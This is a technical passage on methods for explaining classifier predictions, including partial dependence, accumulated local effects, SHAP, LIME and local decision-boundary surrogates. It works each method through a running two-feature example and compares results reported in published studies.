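With many narrow intervals, the curves become 2·x1 + 1.5·x1² and 1.5·x2², each up to a constant. On the data they add up to 2·x1 + 3·x1², which is exactly the classifier's score, again up to a constant. This is because, by the chain rule, when x1 and x2 rise together the score changes by the sum of its slopes in x1 and x2, both measured where the data lie. Accumulated local effects collect those slopes separately and divide the interaction equally between the two curves. Differencing also keeps x2 out of the curve for x1, because both queries in each pair use the same value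 of x2.

The exact match depends on the data lying on a single line, so that each value of x1 occurs with only one value of x2. If x2 equals x1 in half of the cases and is independent of it in the others, the accumulated curves are 2·x1 + 0.75·x1² and 0.75·x2². Their sum has an R² of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for summed partial dependence. If x1 and x2 are fully independent, both methods give the same curves, with an R² of 0.57.

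Accumulated local effects also need far fewer queries than partial dependence. They take 2n queries per feature regardless of the number of intervals, or 200,000 in the earlier case of 10,000 rows and ten features. Partial dependence with fifty grid points needs 25 times as many. The analyst chooses the number of intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, uses 20 intervals, each with an equal share of the cases, to plot how each feature contributes to the logarithm of a predicted relative hazard in a survival model.

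### What models do off the data

The running example has a formula that holds everywhere, so the scores at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 are as trustworthy as any others. A trained classifier has no such formula, and its predictions where it had no training examples depend on how the learning algorithm happens to extrapolate. Partial dependence uses such predictions whenever features depend on one another. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) mentions a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy, for which the method would query pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

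Hooker and Mentch compared three kinds of model. A linear model extrapolates along a straight line, so its partial dependence curve has the right slope however strongly the features are correlated. For the other two, they simulated 200 cases in which the outcome equaled x1 plus a little noise, and x2 was correlated with x1 at 0.9 but had no effect on the outcome.

The predictions of random forests trained on these data depended on x2 only where there were no cases. In an empty corner of the square, each tree predicts the average of a leaf that extends there from the data. At high x1 and low x2, some of these leaves extend from the end where both features are high and predict a high outcome, while others extend from the end where both are low and predict a low one. The forest averages them into an intermediate prediction, which makes x2 look influential. Neural networks had a different problem,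 which was that the predictions of 100 networks trained on such data varied far more away from the data than near them. The curve therefore depends a good deal on which network is being explained.

Apley's experiment shows that ordinary testing won't catch this problem. He trained small neural networks on 200 cases scattered closely around the line x2 = x1, with the outcome x1 + x2² plus noise, and repeated this 50 times. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated R² between 0.965 and 0.975 against a theoretical limit of 0.972. In many of the repetitions, the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, while the accumulated local effects stayed close to the true effects every time.

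Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, write that the accumulated method avoids extrapolation, while Borgonovo and colleagues list it among the methods that suffer from it. They differ partly over degree. Borgonovo and colleagues show that every query moves a real case by at most the width of one interval, but the moved case is still an invented input.

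Even though the moves are short, accumulated curves can depend heavily on how the classifier scores points just outside the data. Take three classifiers with the scores 2·x1 + 3·x1·x2, 2·x1 + 3·x1² and 2·x2 + 3·x2². When x2 always equals x1, they agree on every real case. Yet their accumulated curves for x1 are 2·x1 + 1.5·x1², 2·x1 + 3·x1² and a flat line, respectively. The curves differ only because the method queries points slightly off the line x2 = x1, where there are no training cases to show how the score should change. In a trained model, the slopes off the line would depend on the learning algorithm as much as on the data.

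### When off-data behavior is the question

Apley, like Hooker and Mentch, judged the curves against the formula that had generated the data. This is the right standard for someone who wants to learn how x1 affects the outcome, but someone explaining a classifier may want to judge them against the classifier's own predictions. If a forest does use x2 in the empty corner, a partial dependence curve that reflects this is a correct average of the forest's outputs. Hooker and Mentch report that such methods don't mislead when applied to the true formula, so the fault lies in the model's extrapolation.

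It is useful to know how the classifier extrapolates, because fraudsters submit unusual combinations of feature values on purpose, and a lender that enters a new market will meet applicants unlike those in its records. Querying the classifier on points unlike the data may also be the only way to find out which of two closely related features it uses, as with the two temperature columns in the bicycle rental data.

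I still don't think this justifies using partial dependence by default. The curve weights each off-data input as if the features were independent, which matches no population the classifier will be used on, including fraudsters. It also averages the scores of those inputs with the scores of realistic ones, so a reader can't tell which produced a bend in the curve. An analyst who cares about unusual inputs would do better to choose the relevant ones and report their scores separately.

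ICE plots make that separation easier. Hooker and Mentch drew each line solid where the feature's value was plausible given the rest of the case, and dashed or dotted elsewhere. In their simulation they knew the joint distribution and set the limit at two standard deviations. With real data, the analyst has to estimate the plausible range, which is hard with many features. They warn against averaging only the solid parts, since this would attribute changes due to x2 to x1, as the marginal plot does.

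### Strong interactions and accumulated curves

Accumulated local effects correct for feature dependence but do much less to address interactions. When the features are independent, the accumulated local effects curve for x2 in the running example is as flat as its partial dependence curve.

When x2 equals x1, the accumulated curves match every score, but they can still mislead about how a single case's score would change. Suppose a case has x1 = −0.9 and x2 = −0.9, and someone raises x1 to 0.9 and leaves x2 alone. The curve for x1 rises by 3.6, but the classifier's score falls by 1.26, because the slope of this case's ICE line is 2 − 2.7 = −0.7. Each stretch of the accumulated curve comes from a different group of cases, so a single case need not follow the whole curve. The partial dependence curve also rises by 3.6, so it is wrong for this case too.

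Apley discusses a purer version, the score x1·x2 with two normally distributed features whose correlation is ρ. The partial dependence of each feature is zero. The score's local slope in x1 is x2, which averages ρ·x1 among cases with a given x1, so the accumulated curve is the parabola ½·ρ·(x1² − 1). (Apley's 2016 text omits the one half.) One could argue that the parabola is more revealing, since with a high correlation the score tends to fall as x1 increases when x1 is negative and rise when it is positive. Apley grants this but calls the debate "largely academic", because with a strong interaction neither curve should be read without a plot of the two features together.

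His point applies to importance scores too. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that when features are highly correlated, scores that treat them as independent often differ drastically from scores that account for their dependence, and that both kinds have serious shortcomings.

### Sampling error and bands around the curves

An averaged curve is estimated from a finite sample of cases, and until recently few people had asked how large its error is. Heiß and colleagues split that error into four parts: the model's bias, the model's variance from one training run to the next, and the bias and variance of the curve's estimation. They measure error against the curve of the true relationship. For an analyst explaining one fixed classifier, only the estimation bias and variance count as error, because the curve is supposed to describe the model's mistakes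 too.

The estimation variance of a partial dependence curve at a given value is the variance of the ICE lines there, divided by n. After centering, this variance comes entirely from interactions. If the feature has none, all the centered lines coincide, and a few cases give the same curve as a million. In the running example, the variance of the centered lines at v is 3·v² for both features, so a sample of 100 cases leaves a standard error of about 0.17 at v = 1, where the height of the x1 curve is 2. The true curve for x2 is flat, but its estimate from the same sample will typically have a slight tilt due to sampling error.

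Accumulated local effects average fewer cases in each step, about n/K. In a smooth classifier the steps also shrink as the intervals narrow. In the running example with independent features, the two effects cancel, so both methods have the same sampling error between the two ends of the curve. Accumulated local effects can do worse when the classifier has abrupt jumps. Heiß and colleagues deliberately overfitted boosted trees to simulated data, then estimated the curves with 100 grid points from either all 1,250 training cases or 250 validation cases. For a feature with an interaction, the total variance of the partial dependence curve rose from 0.09 on the training cases to 0.11 on the validation cases, while that of accumulated local effects rose from 1.02 to 4.66. The larger rise is unsurprising with only two or three validation cases per interval. For a well-tuned model, the variance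 of accumulated local effects rose only from 0.03 to 0.09.

Practitioners have long disagreed about whether to compute such curves on training data or held-out data. In these simulations, reusing the training data caused negligible bias, even for overfitted models, and the larger sample usually mattered more. The best results often came from cross-validation, in which the researchers trained five models on different parts of the data and averaged their curves. This is sensible for learning about the world but does not help with an audit, because none of the five models is the classifier under audit. The evidence comes from a few low-dimensional simulations with two kinds of model.

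A confidence band should likewise match the question. *Green Finance and Carbon Emissions* uses a Bayesian tree method, which produces many plausible models, and builds bands for partial dependence from the quantiles of their predictions. Other researchers retrain the model several times. Both approaches show how far the curve might have differed with another model from the same or similar data, but neither is possible with only query access. Someone with only that access can resample the cases, recompute the curve each time and report the spread. This needs no further queries if the scores behind the ICE lines were saved.

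Most bands are pointwise, so a 95% band has a 95% chance of covering the true height at any one feature value. Its chance of covering the whole curve is usually lower. If the errors at 20 grid points were independent, a pointwise band would cover all 20 heights only 36% of the time. Neighboring errors are related, however, and in the running example the x1 curve tilts as a whole, so a pointwise band there covers everything or almost nothing. Claims about a curve's shape, such as that it rises throughout, need a uniform band, which is wide enough to contain the entire curve with the stated probability. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) explains uniform bands for a related kind of curve, which plots the effect of a treatment against another variable.

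Neither kind of band measures how much individual cases differ. With 10,000 cases, the 95% band around the x1 curve at v = 1 extends about 0.03 on either side of 2, while the ICE lines at that point range from −1 to 5.

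## Curves assembled from explanations of single predictions

SHAP and LIME explain one prediction at a time by giving each feature a number. An analyst who explains several hundred predictions can plot one feature's numbers against its values and draw a curve through the points. But two applicants with the same income can get different numbers for income, so the points may not lie on a single curve.

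### The Shapley value of a feature

SHAP takes its numbers from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture when what each member adds depends on who has already joined. In SHAP the members are features, and the proceeds are the classifier's score. Let v(S) be the average score given only the values of the features in the set S. With p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

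φj = Σ [|S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other features. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. The second is the change in the average score when feature j is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding feature j, taken over all orderings.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a small disease model that predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with an average of 20. For a patient with both symptoms, adding fever first raises the prediction from 20 to 40, and adding it second raises it from 40 to 80. Fever's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 30, and cough's is also 30. When the researchers asked 34 people to divide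 the 60-point difference between the patient's risk and the average, the most common answer was an even split.

The changes along any ordering add up to the same total, so a case's attributions always sum to its score minus the mean score. This property, called local accuracy, is also a useful check on software. Selbæk and Hammer warn that the standard SHAP program for trees returns attributions for the probability when it explains a scikit-learn classifier, so an analyst who expects log-odds will find that the sums don't match.

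The formula requires many queries. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and averaging each over 100 background cases takes about 100,000 queries per explained case, or 30 million for 300 cases. Kernel SHAP, a popular approximation, samples the subsets and fits the attributions by weighted least squares. For tree ensembles, Lundberg and colleagues developed an exact method that explains a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds, but it requires access to the trees.

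### Replacing the features left out

A classifier needs a value for every feature, so v(S) depends on what replaces the features outside S. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) describes three options. The baseline version uses a fixed reference value. The marginal version copies the missing values from randomly drawn cases, whether or not they match the case being explained on the features in S. The conditional version copies them only from cases that do match. In software, the marginal version is often called "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

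For a single feature, the marginal v is the partial dependence at that feature's value, so it relies on off-data inputs in the same way. The conditional v avoids them but requires estimating the distribution of the missing features given the others. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) identifies this estimation as the main difficulty.

The two versions agree when the features are independent, as in the running example. The average score is 0 with no features, 2·x1 with x1 alone, 0 with x2 alone, and 2·x1 + 3·x1·x2 with both. So x1 adds 2·x1 if it comes first and the whole score if it comes second, while x2 adds nothing if it comes first and 3·x1·x2 if it comes second. Averaging gives

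φ1 = 2·x1 + 1.5·x1·x2 and φ2 = 1.5·x1·x2.

They add up to the score exactly, with each feature receiving half of the interaction.

### A fan of dots

A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. In the running example, the dots for x1 meet at x1 = 0 and spread out on both sides. At x1 = 1 they range from 0.5 to 3.5. Their average at every x1 is 2·x1, the same curve that regression and partial dependence give. The dots for x2 also spread out on both sides of zero, but their average is flat.

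The fan is narrower than the set of ICE lines for the same feature, one in six of which slopes downward. Cases with the same x2 lie on a straight line in the x1 plot, with a slope of 2 + 1.5·x2, which is between 0.5 and 3.5. Half of the interaction is in the other feature's plot, so this one suggests that raising x1 always raises the score. But a case with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.8 has an attribution of +0.4 for x1, and raising x1 slightly would lower its score. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, stress that Shapley values depend on the case's own coordinates and are unrelated to the slope of the model around it.

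Dependence plots can still be informative on real data. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) plots systolic blood pressure in a model of mortality, with one dot per person. The plot reproduces the known bend in risk between 120 and 140 mmHg, and the dots spread vertically because blood pressure interacts with other features. In a model of chronic kidney disease, coloring the dots by blood urea nitrogen partly explained the spread. Coloring works best when one other feature causes most of the spread. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* notes that a clear pattern is hard to find when interactions are complex.

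SHAP plots can obscure where a feature has little effect. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) compares plots for a standard test function with five features, two of which interact. Both the SHAP plots and the centered ICE plots showed the interaction, but the SHAP plots did not make clear that the two features have almost no effect when both are small.

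Many analysts don't plot the attributions. According to *φ-Table* (2025), the usual summary ranks features by their mean absolute attribution, which in the running example is 1 for x1 and 0.375 for x2. The nonzero value for x2 shows that it matters, which the averaged curve does not show, but the ranking gives no direction or shape for either feature.

### Binning the dots

The dots must be smoothed to form a curve. Averaging at each distinct feature value, as Tan and colleagues did, does little smoothing when the feature is a continuous measurement whose values rarely repeat. Selbæk and Hammer divide the feature's range into 20 quantile bins, each with about the same number of cases, and merge any bin with fewer than ten cases into its neighbor. Each bin contributes one point, at the average feature value and average attribution of its cases. Straight lines join the points, and the curve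 is constant beyond the outermost ones. The curve is then centered as usual.

Interactions make this curve noisy even when the attributions are exact. With 300 explained cases in the running example, each bin has 15 dots. In the last bin, the attributions for x1 have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so their average, which is 1.9, has a standard error of about 0.2. The flat curve for x2 has the same standard error at its ends. More bins would follow the shape more closely but leave fewer dots in each. Selbæk and Hammer say they did not test other bin counts.

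### Turning LIME slopes into contributions

LIME's local linear model gives a slope for each feature. To put the slopes on the same footing as attributions, Selbæk and Hammer multiply each one by the distance between the feature's value and its mean:

φj = βj · (xj − mean of xj)

They then bin the results exactly as for SHAP. Suppose LIME used such a small neighborhood that it recovered the exact slopes of the running example, 2 + 3·x2 for x1 and 3·x1 for x2. For the case x1 = 0.5, x2 = −0.8, with a score of −0.2, the results are:

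| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| LIME slope | −0.4 | 1.5 | |
| LIME contribution | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

SHAP and LIME disagree about the sign for x1, and LIME's contributions don't add up to the score. Each LIME contribution includes the whole interaction, so the sum counts it twice. The local model's intercept, 1.2 here, corrects for this, but the conversion discards the intercept. Selbæk and Hammer call the LIME contributions directly comparable to Shapley values because both measure a deviation from a baseline. However, SHAP's baseline is fixed, while LIME's changes from case to case.

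With independent features the difference averages out, and the binned LIME curves are again 2·x1 and a flat line. When x2 always equals x1, the binned curves are 2·x1 + 3·x1² and 3·x2², up to constants, so their sum still contains the interaction twice. In practice LIME also penalizes large coefficients, which shrinks its slopes and makes the curves too flat.

The conversion needs a linear local model, since a local decision tree has no slopes to convert. The sign is also easy to get wrong. In regression mode, the reference LIME program stores the coefficients under one label and a sign-reversed copy under another, and the obvious label to read holds the reversed copy. Selbæk and Hammer now guard against this by running LIME on a model known to increase with a feature and checking that the feature's coefficient is positive.

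### Interpolating sums of attributions

An analyst can skip the curves and predict the score of a new case from the explanations of its neighbors. The method adds up the SHAP values of each nearby case, averages the sums with more weight on closer cases, and adds back the mean score. Selbæk and Hammer show that this construction tests nothing, because it is nearest-neighbor regression on the classifier's own predictions. By local accuracy, each sum is that neighbor's score minus the mean score, so the result is a weighted average of the neighbors' scores.

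The predictions depend only on the sum of the attributions, so replacing 0.4 and −0.6 in the earlier case with 100 and −100.2 would leave every prediction unchanged. The method also reproduces the explained cases perfectly, because a case at distance zero gets all the weight. It therefore does worse on new cases for reasons unrelated to SHAP. The same interpolation is valid for LIME, because each local model can make its own prediction for the new case.

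### When the dots form a true curve

Bordt and von Luxburg work out when the dots fall on a curve. Any score can be written as a constant, plus a function of each feature, plus a function of each pair, and so on up to a function of all the features together. There are many ways to do this, and the choice of v selects one. The term for a single feature is f1 = v({1}) − v(∅), the term for a pair is f12 = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), and larger groups follow the same pattern. They prove that the Shapley value of feature i is

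φi = fi + ½ · Σ fij + ⅓ · Σ fijk + …

where the sums run over all pairs, triples and larger groups that include i. Each interaction is thus shared equally among its features. The correspondence also works in reverse, since every such decomposition defines a v whose Shapley values follow this formula.

If the classifier is additive, marginal Shapley values recover its curves exactly, however strongly the features depend on one another. Conditional Shapley values also do so if the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on census data about travel and ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings. The Shapley values they plotted for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's own curve, which has abrupt steps.

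If the classifier has interactions between features, the attributions mix them with the single-feature terms. Different classifiers can then have the same Shapley values, and a feature in several interactions can get an attribution of zero because their contributions cancel out. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, tested SHAP, LIME and other methods on models whose additive parts they knew, and every method began to fail as the interactions became more numerous and complex.

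Reporting the interactions separately removes the scatter. In a nearest-neighbor income classifier, the dots for age scattered widely until Bordt and von Luxburg gave interactions their own terms. Separating pairs and then groups of four brought the dots closer to a curve, and separating groups of all sizes produced an exact curve. Lundberg and colleagues separate pairs with SHAP interaction values, which leave 2·x1 for x1 alone in the running example. But interactions among many features are hard to estimate. In a test on artificial checkerboard functions, an interaction among three features could be measured precisely, while one among seven could be detected but would have needed far too many samples to measure.

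### Vertical spread when features are dependent

Vertical spread is a less reliable sign of interaction when the features depend on one another. Bordt and von Luxburg give the example of the score x1 + x2, where the two features are normally distributed with correlation ρ. This classifier has no interaction, but the conditional Shapley value of x1 is (1 + ρ/2)·x1 − (ρ/2)·x2. At ρ = 0.8 it is 1.4·x1 − 0.4·x2, so the dots scatter. The marginal Shapley value is x1, so its dots lie on a straight line.

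The opposite error is possible with marginal values. When x2 always equals x1 in the running example, the marginal attributions are 2·x1 + 1.5·x1² − 0.5 for x1 and 1.5·x2² − 0.5 for x2. Neither plot has any vertical spread, even though the classifier has a strong interaction, because each value of x1 occurs with only one value of x2. The curves match the accumulated local effects and, like them, can't predict what happens if x1 changes alone. The conditional values are x1 + 1.5·x1² − 0.5 for both features, which gives x2 half the credit for the 2·x1 term, although the classifier computes that term from x1 only.

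Enouen and Liu prefer conditional values, arguing that the marginal and baseline versions overemphasize the model's algebra at the expense of the statistical structure of the data. But when the goal is to explain a particular classifier, its algebra is what needs explaining, so marginal values seem the better default even though they query the model off the data. The choice may matter less in practice. Selbæk and Hammer found almost no difference in how well curves from the two versions reproduced tree ensembles trained on real data.

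Enouen and Liu also propose fitting an additive model to the same data and checking whether it matches the black box. If it does, they argue, SHAP explanations can generally be trusted. But the score x1 + x2 passes perfectly, and its conditional attributions still scatter. Failing the check is more informative, because it suggests that the attributions contain interactions that one-feature plots can't separate. Enouen and Liu found a large gap between additive models and neural networks in classifying photographs of birds.

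## Approximating the decision boundary around one case

A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know about one decision. In the running example, the case x1 = 0.5, x2 = −0.9 has a score of 1 − 1.35 = −0.35, so its label is negative. The global curve for x1 rises, but below x2 = −2/3 the score falls as x1 increases. Raising x1 to 1 lowers this case's score to −0.70, and no increase in x1 will change the label. Raising x2 by just over 0.233 will change it, because that moves the case across the nearest part of the decision boundary, the line x2 = −2/3.

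At this point, the score has a slope of −0.7 in x1 and 1.5 in x2. A local surrogate, fitted only near this case, should recover those slopes, or at least the nearby boundary.

### LIME step by step

The best-known local surrogate is LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues. For a table of numbers it has four steps:

1. Perturb. LIME draws many artificial cases, taking each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data.
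2. Query. The classifier returns a probability for each artificial case.
3. Weight. Each artificial case gets the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the case being explained and σ is the kernel width. A small σ means that only close neighbors count.
4. Fit. LIME selects a few features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits a linear model to them by weighted least squares.

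The coefficients are the explanation. Vlassopoulos (2019), in *Decision Boundary Approximation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, points out that the first step doesn't involve the case at all. The artificial cases are centered on the average of the training data, and only the weights make the explanation local. (For text and images, LIME does start from the case and randomly deletes words or patches. It therefore can't show that a word missing from a message affected its label.)

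### What the kernel width does

For the running example, the effect of the weights can be calculated exactly if the surrogate is fitted to the log-odds and keeps both features. A normal distribution multiplied by this kernel is another normal distribution, so the weighted sample behaves like an ordinary sample centered between the data average and the case. With distances in standard deviations, the center lies a fraction 2/(σ² + 2) of the way from the average to the case. The fitted slopes are the gradient of the score at that center, not at the case.

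| Kernel width σ | Center of the weighted sample | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 | R² on the weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (0.50, −0.90) | −0.70 | 1.50 | Close to 1 |
| 0.25 | (0.48, −0.87) | −0.62 | 1.45 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | (0.44, −0.80) | −0.40 | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| 1.06 (LIME's default) | (0.32, −0.58) | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 2 | (0.17, −0.30) | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Very large | (0, 0) | 2.00 | 0 | 0.57 |

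The slope for x1 turns positive, which is the wrong sign, once the kernel width σ exceeds about 0.84, as it does at LIME's default of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. The default surrogate still gives the case a score of −0.175 and the correct label, so checking the label wouldn't reveal the error. If LIME may keep only one feature, it keeps x2 at widths up to about 1.5 and x1 at larger widths. With a very wide kernel, the local explanation is the same as the global one. If the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, the fit recovers the same slopes at every width.

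A narrow kernel makes the approximation more local but wastes queries. At a width of 0.25, 5,000 artificial cases carry about as much information as 65 equally weighted ones. With ten features, a million carry about as much as one, even when the case being explained is at the average of the data. The default width grows with the number of features partly to avoid this, which makes the approximation less local. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) note in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that the default exceeds 1 with two or more features and cannot be regarded as truly local.

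Vlassopoulos adds that the best kernel width should depend on how far the case is from the boundary, and that LIME has no rule for choosing it. If the case is far from the boundary and the kernel is narrow, the probabilities nearby may hardly vary, which leaves little to fit. If the kernel is wide, several parts of the boundary can influence one line. In his example, the case is in the middle of a square region with a boundary on each side, and LIME's line runs diagonally and matches none of the sides.

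### Sampling around the nearest boundary point

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that changing the kernel width is not enough, because LIME's artificial cases are in the wrong place. They claim that LIME tends to hide features that matter only in small areas behind those that matter across the whole data set. To illustrate this, they trained a random forest on 1,000 points in two crescent shapes and explained three scattered points. The boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three lines had similar slopes, close to that of a single line fitted to the whole data set. The calculation above shows the same pattern, because a wide kernel pulls every case's sample toward the same average.

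One alternative to sampling around the case is to find the boundary first and sample there. A search called Growing Spheres generates points in a sphere around the case and enlarges the sphere until it contains a point with the other label. The method then draws points evenly within a second sphere centered on that border point, gets their labels from the classifier and fits the linear surrogate to them. Because the second sphere straddles the boundary, the sample contains both classes, which sampling around the case can't guarantee.

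Laugel and colleagues measured local fidelity on points spread evenly through a small sphere around the case, not around the border point. For the four real data sets, the radius was 5% of the distance from the case to the farthest data point. They scored fidelity by AUC, which is 1 if the surrogate ranks all points of one class above all points of the other and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. All the classifiers were random forests.

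| Data set | LIME | LIME with a tuned, narrower kernel | Sampling around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the artificial data, tuning the kernel closes almost the whole gap. On the real data it hardly helps, and sampling around the boundary beats it by 0.09 to 0.15. These results support the argument well, although the researchers were testing their own method. The AUC is also undefined when the small sphere doesn't reach the boundary, because all its points then have the same label. Laugel and colleagues mention a radius too small to cover the boundary as a problem they had not yet solved.

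In the running example, the boundary point nearest the case is (0.5, −2/3). Within a radius of 0.3 of that point, the label depends only on x2, so a linear surrogate fitted there gives x1 a weight of 0. For x1, the global curve has a slope of 2, LIME at its default width gives 0.27, and the gradient is −0.7. The gradient and the boundary surrogate are both correct, because raising x1 lowers the score but has no effect on whether the case crosses this part of the boundary.

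Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, argue that explanations should depend only on the decision boundary. Classifiers often output poorly calibrated probabilities, and a person refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have cut the estimated default risk from 0.62 to 0.61. They would want to know what would have changed the decision.

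This is a reasonable position for that applicant, but the boundary moves with the threshold. If the lender requires a log-odds of 1.39 instead of 0, the boundary point nearest the case is about (0.91, −0.16), at a distance of 0.85. Raising x1 helps at that point, so x1 has a positive weight, whereas its weight is zero when the threshold is 0.

### Finding boundary points by binary search

Growing a sphere takes a lot of computation when there are many features, because the search has to explore all directions. Vlassopoulos instead searches along straight lines from the case to what he calls rivals, which are real cases that the classifier puts in the opposite class. The label must change somewhere on each line, so the search queries the midpoint. If the midpoint has the rival's label, it replaces the rival, and otherwise it replaces the case, so each query halves the remaining gap.

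In the running example, the point (0.8, 0.2) is a rival with a score of 2.08. The first three queries go as follows:

| Midpoint queried | Score | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| (0.65, −0.35) | 0.62 | The rival |
| (0.575, −0.625) | 0.07 | The rival |
| (0.5375, −0.7625) | −0.15 | The case |

After ten queries, the gap has shrunk from 1.14 to about 0.001. The search ends near (0.564, −0.667), 0.242 from the case, while the true nearest boundary point is 0.233 away. A single rival rarely lies in exactly the direction of the nearest boundary point, so the method repeats the search for several of the closest rivals and keeps the boundary point closest to the case.

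The number of model queries hardly depends on the number of features, since each search is one-dimensional, and the method needs only predicted labels. If the line crosses the boundary more than once, the search finds one crossing, not necessarily the nearest. Vlassopoulos also argues that searching between real cases keeps the midpoints close to the data. This holds if the data lie on a flat surface, but if the surface is curved, the midpoint of two cases can fall away from the data.

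To sample around the boundary point, the method makes two copies of it for each feature, one with the feature raised and one with it lowered by a set amount. Each artificial case is a random weighted average of all the copies. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to the black box's labels for these cases, and its coefficients point in the direction of the smallest change that would switch the label. Vlassopoulos noticed that the averaging crowds the samples around the boundary point as features are added. The typical sample lies 45% of the set amount from the boundary point with two features and 7% with a hundred.

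The 2020 version extends this to images, for which distances between pixel values mean little. Vlassopoulos and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild the image from it. The method searches and samples among these compressed descriptions. The user supplies labeled examples of attributes that they understand, such as smiling, and the surrogate is linear in these attributes, so it can correspond to a curved boundary among pixels. They tested the method on generated pictures of flowers, where two known rules about measurements such as petal length and color determined the class. They report that it recovered the rules' coefficients with high accuracy from a network that classified the pictures almost perfectly. On photographs of celebrities, they used it to show that blurriness and open mouths improperly affected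 the classifications.

The autoencoder is another source of error, because the classifier may give the rebuilt image a different label from the original. The explanation then doesn't describe the classifier's decision on the original image. Vlassopoulos and colleagues changed the autoencoder's training to make this less likely.

### Surrogates that bend

A linear surrogate fits poorly wherever the score or the boundary curves within the neighborhood. One remedy is to add squares and products of features. In the running example, a degree-two polynomial reproduces the score exactly at any kernel width because the score's only nonlinear term is x1·x2. However, 30 features produce 465 squares and products, so quadratic versions of LIME can gain fidelity but lose readability, as Shrestha and colleagues note. They also describe LEMNA, a 2018 explanation method for security software that approximates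 curved local boundaries with a mixture of Gaussian components.

HF-LIME changes both the sampling and the surrogate. It takes its sampling from an earlier method, LEMON, which chooses a random direction from the case and then a random distance, distributed so that the sample already follows the kernel. This avoids querying distant points that would get almost no weight. The surrogate uses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which build a function from hinges. A hinge such as max(0, x − t) is zero up to the knot t and then rises linearly. A stepwise search picks the knots, and products of hinges can represent interactions.

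Shrestha and colleagues compared LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME on five data sets, with three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. They measured the error in predicted probability on 50,000 new points drawn around each case with the same kernel.

- HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's.
- LEMON, which keeps a linear surrogate, had an error 47% lower than LIME's.
- HF-LIME's error was on average 32% lower than LEMON's.

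The 32% is the fairest estimate of what the splines add, because LEMON uses the same sampling as HF-LIME. LIME is a weak baseline in these tests. For a neural network on the breast cancer data at the default width, its error was 0.985, while always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. LEMON's error there was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287. This is one of only two combinations out of 90 in which LEMON had the lower error. The splines helped most consistently with random forests. On the diabetes data at a width of 0.1, for example, the errors were 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME.

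These figures measure how well the surrogate fits probabilities around the case, not how well it locates the boundary, which may lie outside the neighborhood. Laugel and colleagues' objection to LIME therefore applies here too.

Shrestha and colleagues consider MARS about as interpretable as linear regression. That seems generous, because a feature may have several hinges, and each hinge's effect depends on which side of its knot the case lies. HF-LIME takes each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and combines the coefficients for each feature. Suppose the surrogate contains 2·max(0, x − t) + 2·max(0, t − x), a V with its bottom at t. Adding the coefficients would give the feature 4, but the slope is −2 below t and 2 above it. Showing the bent line would be more faithful than reducing it to a number.

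### Trees with soft splits

A decision tree can also serve as a local surrogate, but its boundary consists of steps parallel to the axes. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) smooth out these steps. They fit an ordinary tree to the perturbed cases and convert it into an equivalent small neural network. They then replace each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition and adjust all the splits and leaf values together to match the classifier more closely. Their black box was a neural network with four hidden layers, and they measured R² on perturbed neighbors of each case.

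| Data set | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
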